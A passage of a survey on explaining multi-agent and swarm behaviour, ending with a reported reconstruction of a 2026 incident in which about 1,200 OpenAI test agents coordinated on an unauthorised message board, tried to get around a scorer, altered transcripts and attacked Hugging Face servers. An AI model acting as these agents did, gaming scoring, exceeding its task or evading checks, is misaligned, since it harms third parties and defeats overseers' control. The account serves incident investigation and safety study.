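Mahjoub and colleagues report that their measure correlates strongly with exact Shapley values in foraging and warehouse simulations. But the measure compares each agent only with the full team, so in the lift example it would give B and C no credit. It also uses only the reward from the same step. In the warehouse simulation, robots earn rewards only on delivery, so a robot that moved out of another's way ten steps before a delivery would get no credit for it.

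The measure has been useful for finding faults in training. In the foraging task, one learning algorithm had unexpectedly beaten another, and Mahjoub and colleagues found that the better algorithm's agents contributed more equally. Teams whose members did not share network weights contributed less equally and performed worse. These correlations suggest where the weaker teams went wrong but do not prove it.

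Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, estimate how much each agent matters at each time step, which an average doesn't show. They train a second set of agents, called masking agents. Each one watches a member of the original team and decides at every step whether to replace that member's action with a random one. The masking agents are trained to keep the team's reward close to its usual level, but they get a bonus for every action they replace. If they learn not to replace a member's action in a certain situation, that action is presumably important.

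The researchers tested this on seven tasks. Attacks on the agents that the method marked as important did 14% to 289% more damage than attacks guided by earlier methods. This is stronger evidence than a sensible-looking ranking, because the researchers disturbed the agents and measured the result. The method could still misjudge interchangeable agents. In the lift example, the masking agents could disturb either B or C without loss, but not both, so they might learn to protect one and mark the other as unimportant. The method doesn't need access to the original networks, but it does need a simulator to train the new ones.

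*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) combines Shapley values with a causal model and adds measures of what the agents achieve only together. Shapley values don't show this because they divide the whole reward among individuals. In the lift example, no robot earns anything alone, so the entire reward of 6 depends on cooperation. Weinberg tested the method on four kinds of task, where it detected joint effects and took less than a second per dataset. The abstract cites the average size of the agents' scores and their small variation as evidence of accuracy, but these figures show only that the scores are stable, not that they are correct.

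### Responsibility for a single outcome

After an accident, people usually want to know which actions caused it. Under a common legal test, an action is a cause if the accident would not have happened without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows why this test can fail when agents react to each other.

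In the first example, an assassin has two chances to poison someone's water and will use the second only if the water is still clean. The assassin uses the first, and the victim dies. Changing the first action alone would not have saved the victim, because the assassin would have used the second chance. The test therefore counts two actions together as the cause, poisoning the water the first time and, oddly, leaving it alone the second time.

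A well-known definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solves this by letting us hold some actions fixed as they actually happened. If the assassin still leaves the water alone the second time, the first action decides the outcome. But the definition gives the wrong answer when a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and the assassin watches and poisons the other drink. If the antidote goes in the water, the assassin poisons the wine. With the assassin's choice held fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the definition counts the bodyguard's action as a cause of death. In reality, the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

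Triantafyllou and colleagues propose starting with the smallest set of changed actions that would have altered the outcome. An action in the set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it, even with the other changes made. Otherwise, it is only a background condition. In the first example, the first poisoning is the cause and the second chance is a condition. In the second, changing the assassin's action is enough to change the outcome, so the bodyguard is not a cause.

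They also measure how responsible each agent is. An earlier method by Hana Chockler and Halpern divides the number of the agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and conditions. The assassin with a backup plan gets 1/2, while one without a backup plan gets 1, so planning a second attempt halves the responsibility. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the agent's own conditions out of the total:

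$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{m}{|A| + |W| - w}$$

Here |*A*| is the number of actions in the cause and |*W*| is the number of conditions, while *m* and *w* are the numbers of each that belong to the agent. The assassin with a backup plan now gets 1/(1 + 1 − 1) = 1. If an outcome has several possible causes, the method takes a weighted average of the results.

The researchers tested the definitions on 250 games of a card game with two teams of two. One five-round game ended in a draw, and they found 19 minimal combinations of changes that would have let the agents win. The first agent alone could have secured the win by playing either of two other cards in the first round, and the second by playing any of three. As the researchers included more of these details in the average, the second agent's share of the responsibility grew. The division of responsibility therefore depends on a choice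 of weights, even with complete knowledge of the game.

The choice of definition also affected the results. In half of the games with six cards each, at least two of the agents' 12 actions were causes under the Halpern–Pearl definition but conditions under the new one. Across the games, the largest change in the agents' total responsibility from correcting such differences was between 50% and 112%, depending on how the researchers measured it. Which definition is right still depends on whether one shares the researchers' intuitions about the poisoning examples.

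These calculations assume that the investigator knows every agent's policy and every chance event, such as which cards were dealt. Probabilities alone don't determine what would have happened after a different move, because several causal models can fit the same probabilities and predict different outcomes. The original search also tried every combination of alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) proposes a more selective search to reduce the computation, but the investigator still needs the same knowledge.

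An agent's contribution can differ widely from its responsibility for an accident. The robot with the lift has the highest Shapley value, but if B lets go of the load, the fall may be entirely due to B. An agent with almost no average contribution, like the one wandering through Harvest, could still cause a collision once in a thousand runs. Responsibility scores also don't have to add up to 1, because two agents may each have been able to prevent the same accident.

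Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility because blame depends on what the agent believed. A robot that turns into an aisle and hits another robot may be the cause of the collision even though it could not see round the corner. In that case, the fault may lie with the people who decided how far the robots could see.

### Looking inside the networks of a team

All of these methods work from behaviour, rewards or copies of the policies. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) argue that researchers should also examine the trained networks themselves. They suggest using probes to follow what each agent learns during training, comparing internal activity to find agents with similar roles, and decoding the messages that agents learn to send. They also suggest editing the agents' internal activity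 so that they cooperate more or spread out over different sites.

This proposal includes no experiments, and Poupart and colleagues call the directions they outline speculative. They also warn that methods of this kind can produce convincing illusions, and that no known correct explanations exist to check the results against.

The approach could still help explain behaviour that records leave unexplained, such as why the delivery robot waits at an empty doorway. A probe could test whether the robot's network represents another robot approaching that its sensors do not detect. If editing that representation made the robot drive on, this would be good evidence that it had been waiting for the other robot. The Sokoban experiments tested a single agent's plan in this way by probing for it square by square, but an expectation about a teammate has no obvious equivalent to the squares of the board.

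## Explaining robot swarms

Many swarm robots follow a few hand-written rules and have no neural network for probes to examine. As with the simulated birds in Boids, the rules explain what each member does but not how the group behaves, and a group can make a choice that none of its members made.

### A choice between two sites

Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues (2016), in *Collective decision with 100 Kilobots*, studied such a choice. Kilobots are cheap robots about three centimetres wide that move on vibrating motors and exchange infrared messages over about 20 centimetres. They started in a central "nest" with a red site on one side and a blue site on the other. The red site had a quality of 1 and the blue site 0.5, and the researchers wanted most of the swarm to settle on red. Half of the robots favoured red at the start and half favoured blue. Each robot then repeated four steps:

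1. It advertises the site it favours to robots nearby in the nest. The average advertising time is 8.4 minutes multiplied by the site's quality, so 8.4 minutes for red and 4.2 for blue.
2. In the last three seconds, it collects its neighbours' opinions, adds its own and adopts the majority view. If there is a tie, it keeps its own opinion.
3. It travels to the site it now favours and reads the quality from a beacon.
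4. It returns to the nest and starts again.

The rule does not require any robot to compare the two sites. For example, suppose robots 1 and 2 favour red and robots 3 and 4 favour blue. All four are in the nest, and each hears from two others before it decides.

| | One order of meetings | Another order |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Robot 3 hears 1 and 2, and switches to red | Robot 1 hears 3 and 4, and switches to blue |
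| Second decision | Robot 4 hears 1 and 3, and switches to red | Robot 2 hears 1 and 3, and switches to blue |
| Result | All four favour red | All four favour blue |

Each time a robot switches, the complete explanation is that two neighbours disagreed with it. But none of these explanations depends on which site is better, and the group's choice depends on whether robot 3 or robot 1 happened to decide first. Shapley values wouldn't help either, because they would give identical robots equal credit whatever happened in this run.

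### Why the better site usually wins

The quality of a site affects the outcome only through the advertising time. Valentini and colleagues wrote equations for a very large swarm whose members mix well, and these show how the effect works. Let *p* be the share of advertising robots that favour red, and suppose again that each robot hears two neighbours. A robot that favours red switches only if both neighbours favour blue, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)². A robot that favours blue switches with a probability of *p*². Robots that favour blue also finish advertising twice as often, so red's gains and losses per minute are in proportion to

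$$\text{gains} = \frac{(1-p)\,p^2}{4.2}, \qquad \text{losses} = \frac{p\,(1-p)^2}{8.4}$$

At *p* = 0.5, the gains are twice the losses. They are equal when 2*p* = 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1/3. Above that value, red tends to gain support until all the robots agree, and below it blue does.

If each robot hears four neighbours instead of two, the same calculation puts the balance point at about 38%, so the swarm settles on the worse site from more starting positions. The swarm also reaches agreement sooner, because a larger group reflects the current majority more reliably. In an older design, each robot copies one random neighbour. This design has no balance point, and red gains on average from any mixed start, but agreement takes longer. In simulations of the Kilobot task, the majority rule was 1.89 times as fast.

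The researchers ran the real robots in 90-minute runs, ten with groups of at most five and ten with groups of up to 25. A broad majority favoured red at the end of all 20 runs. The swarm reached 90% agreement after about 66 to 80 minutes with the smaller groups and 55 to 69 minutes with the larger ones. It almost never reached 100%, possibly because of faulty robots. Some had motors so badly calibrated that they couldn't reach a site and so couldn't change their opinion.

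The real swarms started well above the balance point, so only the simulations show chance meetings changing the result. Valentini and colleagues simulated a swarm of 100 robots 25,000 times from each of many starting positions. Near the balance point, the same starting numbers led to red in some runs and to blue in others.

The 20 real swarms therefore chose red because it began with half of the support and its supporters advertised for twice as long. This explanation is short and correct without mentioning any individual robot. For a simulated swarm that started near the balance point and chose blue, a full explanation would have to include the sequence of meetings, which is long even in a small experiment. In one run with the larger groups, the Kilobots logged 652 decisions.

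Those logs recorded the number of neighbours at each decision, and the researchers downloaded them by cable afterwards to estimate an average. Reconstructing the meetings between robots would require more data. The robots already send a random identifying number with each opinion, so that no robot counts the same neighbour twice. If they also stored the numbers they received, along with the opinions and the time, an investigator could work out which robots had influenced which, as long as the robots' clocks agreed.

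### When only simulation gives the answer

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) offers a philosophical account of why knowing the rules may not be enough. He calls a state of a whole system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rules step by step. External conditions include the starting state, anything that enters the system later and every chance event.

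Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three of them are. A five-cell shape called the R pentomino spreads irregularly under these rules. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows forever is to run the game, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau stresses that even a calculator far faster than a human would have to go through the steps, so human limits aren't the reason.

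For the Kilobots, the chance events include each random turn and each randomly drawn advertising time. Even someone who knows the rule perfectly can't predict how a close run will end without following it through. A new simulation afterward, with fresh random numbers, shows what such swarms tend to do. To reproduce what this particular swarm did, it would need a record of the actual chance events.

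The written rules also leave out some of the physics. Valentini and colleagues' equations predicted the right course of events but had it happening about three times too fast, so the researchers adjusted the time scale by hand. They suspect that the real robots slowed one another down by getting in each other's way. A worse problem would arise if supporters of red gathered near the red site and supporters of blue near the blue one. Each robot would then hear mostly from robots that shared its opinion, and the swarm might never agree.

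A successful simulation may also be a poor explanation. Bedau concedes that such derivations are full of accidental detail, that nobody may be able to understand them, and that they can obscure a simpler explanation at the level of the group. The balance point is one such simpler explanation. It also shows that the same run can be emergent under one description and not under another. A short calculation shows that most robots will end up favouring red, but not that robot 57 will switch in the 41st minute.

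Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition is too broad. A patternless jumble of living and dead cells may also be impossible to derive without simulation, yet nobody would call it an emergent phenomenon that needs explaining. She would also require the state to be compressible, meaning that it has a description shorter than a list of every part. For example, "All 100 robots favour red" is much shorter than a list of 100 opinions, but a random mixture of opinions has no such summary.

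This correction is sensible if the aim is to define emergence, but it helps less with explaining a decision, because a state that is easy to describe can still have a history that is hard to describe. Berenstain argues that her version answers an objection by the philosopher Wilson, that needing a simulation is only a fact about what we can know and not about the system itself. The dispute matters little for explanation, since a limit on what people can work out is a problem for an investigator either way.

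### What specialists would ask a swarm

Few swarm operators will want a list of 652 decisions. In *Outlining the design space of eXplainable swarm (xSwarm)*, Naiseh, Soorati and Ramchurn (2023) asked 26 swarm specialists what they would want to know. Their online questionnaire described a swarm of drones searching for survivors after a hurricane. It included two failures, one in which the swarm suddenly stopped on the way to the search area and another in which it didn't find all the casualties. The specialists suggested explanations for each failure and wrote the questions they would ask to debug it. The table shows how often each topic came up.

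| Topic | Explanations | Debugging questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus among the robots | 24 | 18 |
| Path planning | 22 | 14 |
| Communication | 19 | 6 |
| Hardware | 16 | 5 |
| Scheduling of tasks | 14 | 8 |
| Design of the swarm | 5 | 6 |

Questions about consensus included how many robots had detected the casualties and which features of a casualty they agreed on. One specialist also wanted to know whether one opinion was dominant and how it would develop. A count of opinions can answer the earlier questions, but the specialist's needs something like the balance point. Questions about scheduling were often "why not" or "what if" questions, such as what would happen if two groups of drones swapped tasks.

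The specialists also named three difficulties:

- Explanations have a cost. They take computing time, and reading one in an emergency can distract the operator or delay a response.
- More robots make explanations more complicated, and much of the added information is irrelevant to the person reading it.
- Explanations may be wrong because messages are missing or out of date. One specialist thought it might be better to show nothing than to show an explanation that no longer matched the swarm's state.

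A questionnaire about imaginary failures can show what specialists think of, but not why swarms fail. When asked why the drones suddenly stopped, one specialist suggested that they were charging their batteries as planned, another that they were avoiding obstacles, and a third that they were waiting for slower members. All three explanations are plausible, but nobody had run the mission, so there was no correct answer to compare them with. A high count for consensus also doesn't mean that disagreement causes more failures than faulty sensors do. The choice of scenario probably affected the counts too, since specialists are likely to ask about the route when a swarm stops on its way somewhere.

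The study also can't show whether answers to these questions would help anyone run a swarm better. About 60% of the specialists had no more than five years' experience in the field, and none of them took part as an operator in a live mission. Naiseh and colleagues say their list is incomplete and reflects only the views of experts.

### Several drones explaining themselves at once

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations on people watching a simulated mission. Their interface shows the drones on a map, with the video from each one at the side. The drones act on their own, and the operator steps in if something goes wrong. When a drone changes its behaviour, the interface explains why, for example that the drone has detected mist and is flying lower and slower to see better.

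Of the 26 students who saw a prototype, 83% couldn't understand or check all the events that happened at the same time. The revised version puts a short label next to the drone on the map. A larger box with details and camera images appears only if the drone's confidence in its decision is below a threshold.

In the main study, 78 crowd workers each watched one of five videos lasting about 90 seconds, and seven people with drone experience watched all five. In two of the videos, one drone correctly reported a person while another reported mist that wasn't there. One of these videos used the short explanations and the other the detailed ones. Among the crowd workers, 64% of those who saw the short explanations were aware of both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48% of those who saw the detailed ones.

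Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations made it harder to keep track of the mission. The workers' most common written complaint, that things happened too fast, is consistent with this. But the 78 workers were spread over five videos, so the difference between short and detailed explanations amounts to only a few people. Shorter explanations didn't make the task feel easier. The median workload rating was 86 with short explanations and 84.5 with detailed ones, compared with 66 and 72.5 in the two videos with a single event.

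More worryingly, false explanations misled people. In one video, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to track it. Crowd workers answered only 23% of the questions about the state of that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% when a single drone correctly reported mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person.

The researchers take this as evidence that explanations worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it. However, every video included explanations, so the study can't show whether people would have noticed more errors without them. The two videos also differed in difficulty, and many people who watched the drone track an object said they had trouble recognising things in its video. The results do show that people given an explanation could still miss a drone's mistake, even when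 the video that contradicted it was on the same screen.

When there was one event, more than 80% of the crowd workers looked at the drone's video or wanted to, but when one true and one false report came in at the same time, only about 20% said they had looked at the video from both drones. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend prioritizing explanations of decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission, and limiting each explanation to about four pieces of information. But if a system uses the drone's own confidence to decide what to show, it will give the shortest explanation when the drone is confident and wrong, much as a video summary based on an agent's own values leaves out the dangers the agent never learned about.

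### The group or its members

These participants had trouble with two events among a handful of drones. Explaining the behaviour of each robot in a swarm of 100 to one person in this way would not work. Naiseh and colleagues cite Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), who identify delivering explanations to operators as the main challenge for swarms, because people can't process information about so many individual robots. Naiseh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Mualla and colleagues in which people preferred filtered explanations to a full set from every robot, and understood the swarm better with the filtered ones.

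Describing a swarm as a group takes less of an operator's attention than describing each robot, but it can hide important details. Suppose 95 of 100 search drones agree that an area is empty. The other five may have faulty cameras, or they may be the only ones that flew close enough to see a casualty. "95% agreement" is accurate in both cases, so an operator would need to look at the five drones to find out which is true. The best view may therefore depend on the task. In another study that Naiseh and colleagues describe, 100 people used displays that showed either a heat map of the area covered or the individual robots as points, and their preferences varied with the task.

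Another option is to have a planner with readable rules make the decisions that people most need to understand. *Enhancing Trust in Human-AI Interaction Through Explainable Decision Support Systems* (Özcan, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a planner for drone swarms. The planner uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so a battery at 70% might count as "sufficient" to a large degree and "limited" to a small one. Experts write rules such as "if the risk is high and the task has low priority, postpone the task". The planner combines the rules that apply to make a recommendation, and cites those rules to explain it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the boundaries of terms like "sufficient" and the weight of each rule, but can't change the rules themselves.

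An explanation of this kind is faithful in that it cites the rules that produced the recommendation, but the words in those rules can lose their usual meaning. If training shifts the boundary so that a battery at 70% counts mostly as "limited", the planner may report that it is postponing a task because of limited power. The report would accurately reflect the rule but mislead an operator who thinks of 70% as plenty. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that learning could make the system less intuitive in this way, and they plan to restrict how far it can move the boundaries.

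They have not yet tested the planner in simulation or with operators. They searched the literature from 2018 to 2025 and found only eight publications on explainable decision-making for drone swarms. The proposal also covers only the planner's own decisions. The planner's rules can explain why it assigned ten drones to a valley, but not why the drones search one end first if they decide that among themselves, as the Kilobots did when they settled on a site.

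## Reconstructing a real incident with about 1,200 agents

The Kilobots' logs recorded little more than the robots' opinions and how many neighbours they had. Language-model agents leave a fuller record because they write out their reasoning and can message each other in words. In July 2026, hundreds of them attacked a company during a test at OpenAI, and outside researchers used these records to reconstruct what the agents had done and why.

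### What happened

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that in 30–40% of the programs the specified weakness can't be used to retrieve the string, so many agents had an impossible task.

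METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. From the evening of 8 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, many about getting a passing score without solving the task. On 11 July, about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

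About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over three visits. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers, but most of their evidence came from two sources:

- A copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. Most of the entries were fragments of files. The investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages.
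- About 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. If every transcript were that long, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all.

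The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. Their main procedure was roughly this:

1. The investigators described a kind of behaviour to look for, such as helping other agents or trying to alert a human. They did this for 12 kinds of behaviour.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol went through all the transcripts in sections. It listed relevant passages, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
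3. Another AI agent read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the others, looked up the context and wrote a report.
4. The investigators read what they could of these reports and checked selected passages themselves.

The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. For several of the 12 behaviours, including large joint projects, the investigators had no time to read much of it.

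They also linked messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them. This mattered because the agents' compressed messages were often impossible to understand alone. The reasoning just before an agent posted a message usually showed what the message meant, and the reasoning of an agent that read it showed its effect.

Putting events in order took another step, because the transcripts didn't record when each action happened. Some agents had looked up the time, however. If an agent saw the time at steps *a* and *b*, the estimated time of a step *k* between them is

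$$t_k = t_a + \frac{k-a}{b-a}\,(t_b - t_a)$$

For example, if an agent saw 10:00 at step 20 and 10:10 at step 40, the estimate for step 26 is 10:03. To test this method, the investigators hid known times and estimated them from the others. In about 139,000 tests, half of the errors were under about 12 seconds, 99.8% were under five minutes, and the largest was about nine hours. The tests favoured stretches with many known times. OpenAI also supplied the correct times for 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of these. The warehouse robots studied by Boggess and colleagues had no common clock, so this method would not have worked for them.

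### How much of the record they had

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and received another 200 or so during the first visit. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of a break-in. On the second visit, the investigators searched this set for the agents that wrote 15 messages about the attack, but found only three. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

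For the third visit, OpenAI selected transcripts more simply, by searching for any agent that had used the message board. To check this larger set, the investigators had an AI agent trace 100 random messages to the actions that wrote them. It found the exact action for 93. For six more, it identified the likely writer but not the action, for example because the transcript ended too early, and for the last message it found no writer. The detailed breakdown lists seven messages with a likely writer but no action, which would make the total 101, so it probably counts one message twice.

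METR concludes that the agents in the set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the board, and that the transcripts include a bit over 90% of the activity there. The first figure is a reasonable estimate, but a sample of 100 messages is too small to make it precise. If 4% of all messages came from missing agents, a sample of that size would contain at most one such message about 9% of the time. The AI agent may also have matched some messages to the wrong writers, since it was instructed to keep trying with creative methods.

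The check doesn't cover what agents sent each other elsewhere, such as through outside file-sharing services, but the investigators believe this was a small minority of the communication. The reconstruction is still unusually well documented. It might have been badly wrong if the investigators had stopped after the first visit.

### The sequence of events and who organised them

The order of the main events is the best-supported finding. It is based on messages, transcripts and tested time estimates, and it fits what Hugging Face found in its own systems. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face traced the first activity to 9 July and the entry into its production systems to 11 July, and counted 17,613 actions. METR gives the same dates. Nobody outside OpenAI has established why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, a turning point in the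 incident. The investigators suspect that an external process ended their runs.

The agents' division of labour is also fairly clear. One agent with a large budget sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. While this agent was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

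But this coordinator did not lead the attack on Hugging Face. A different agent first suggested looking for useful data there, others found ways in, and new coordinators appeared once hundreds of agents had joined. No single agent's reasoning contains the decision to attack. The group resembled the Kilobots in this, but unlike a Kilobot, each agent could read about the shared project and write down why it was joining.

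The agents also developed rules for working together, such as asking others to hold off from a shared resource or giving them a chance to veto a plan. Sometimes the rules worked. When one agent asked the board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to request access, another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first appears to have dropped the idea. At other times the rules worked less well, as when one agent announced a high-stakes step, allowed only about 40 seconds for objections, which was too short for anyone to respond, and then went ahead.

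It is less certain whether this organisation helped. METR believes the group reached goals that one agent could not have reached alone, partly because some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. But the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period investigated. METR acknowledges that some of the coordination may have distracted them, and that it would take further experiments to judge how difficult their achievements were.

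### Why the agents attacked

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings. As far as the investigators know, submitting those strings would have earned a perfect score. The agents did not submit them, because they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but much of what the agents did over the following days, including the attack, was an attempt to get around it.

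Behaviour alone would not reveal this kind of reason. Someone who saw only the attack might conclude that the agents wanted the answers, just as someone who watched the blackjack agent stop drawing early might conclude that it disliked losing. The evidence for the false belief is strong, since the belief appears in many agents' messages as well as in their reasoning. The belief also explains why they kept working on the scorer after they had the strings.

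For individual motives, an AI agent analysed 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It could give each agent several labels.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
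| Resetting the program that the task was about | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two labels, so the table hardly separates these motives. When the AI agent had to pick one main reason, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and consider the two reasons hard to tell apart. They also found that many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and were just looking for something useful.

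Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This suggests that the other agents' example influenced it, though a chain of thought may not state the real reasons. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for some hours, over 90% joined the attack. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another stopped short of deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but continued in other ways.

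Findings about what the agents did not do are weaker, because a search can miss things. An early search for deception, for example, did not detect that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. When the investigators looked for agents that tried to alert a human, they found between three and six that considered it and none that did it. They also found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks, but they say their search can't rule out a few clearer cases.

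### How reliable the AI analysts were

The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a figure. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

The analysts also tended to take the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too serious, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

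This bias is particularly awkward because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they are not confident they would have. Having a different developer's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, as would planting errors for the analysts to find.

Controlled tests give some idea of how hard this is. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failed tasks from 127 teams of language-model agents. People had marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive error, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have led to success. The best method for identifying the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the step only 14.2%. Giving the model the whole record at once worked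 better for identifying the agent, while having it go through the record step by step worked better for finding the error.

These models were more than a year older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't use the figures to estimate how often the analysts in the Hugging Face investigation were wrong. The question was also different, because a failed task may have one decisive error, while hundreds of agents contributed to the attack and removing one would probably have changed little. Still, the gap between the two accuracies is a reason to trust the analysts more on who took part than on which moment was decisive.

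### Causes that the transcripts don't show

The investigators couldn't rerun the main model's agents under different conditions, such as with a task they could solve or without messages from others, because OpenAI had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident. They also couldn't ask it new questions or examine its internal activity. For the same reason, they couldn't compute formal measures of responsibility, which require every agent's policy.

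The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to cooperate with others in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers, but following this up was outside the investigators' mandate. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives its length as 37 pages, compared with 91 for the outside investigation. Both reports identify the internal model as the main driver, as does OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The two reports are not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied the data for both and drew on the outside findings for its own.

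Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists the main causes OpenAI named: agents exploiting flaws in how they are scored, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission and adopting goals from one another. Most of these describe what the agents did more than why they were inclined to do it. OpenAI also reported that when some agents objected on ethical grounds, others carried on in their place, so an agent could sincerely refuse without changing the outcome.

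The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that, according to OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. It also describes human decisions that no agent's transcript could explain. An internal team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, so only OpenAI's account covers this part of the explanation.

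Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors looked at the scoring instead. As Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports, they found that an agent unable to solve its task got the same failing mark whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and a fail 0, and cheating goes undetected with probability *p*. Admitting failure then has an expected score of 0 and cheating has one of *p*, so cheating is better however small *p* is. If being caught cost 1 point, the expected score for cheating would be

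$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times (-1) = 2p - 1$$

and cheating would pay only if it succeeded more than half the time. Knox considers the scoring probably one of the reasons for what happened. The July runs were evaluations, though, so their scores matter only if the agents had already learned in training to pursue scores of this kind.

An experiment by Anthropic makes that more plausible. According to the same report, Anthropic gave a model tasks with known loopholes and repeatedly rewarded it for using them. The model became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in a cybersecurity exercise it reportedly attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. This is better evidence about causes than reading transcripts, because Anthropic changed the training and observed the result. It shows that rewarding a model for using loopholes can produce this behaviour, but not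 that it did so in OpenAI's model.

### Who decides what outsiders see

OpenAI chose the period under investigation and had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, although the private version contained over 100, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They were allowed to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they say it had not, except where they note it in the report. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

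OpenAI's own report gives readers less evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, objects that it contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words, and none of OpenAI employees' reasoning either. The objection seems fair about motives, because readers can't check the investigators' interpretation of a model's reasoning without quotes from its chain of thought.

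Evaluators' terms of access have varied since then. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a separate review by METR and Redwood, whose results appeared in October 2026. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that METR is now also investigating incidents at Anthropic, but that companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish.

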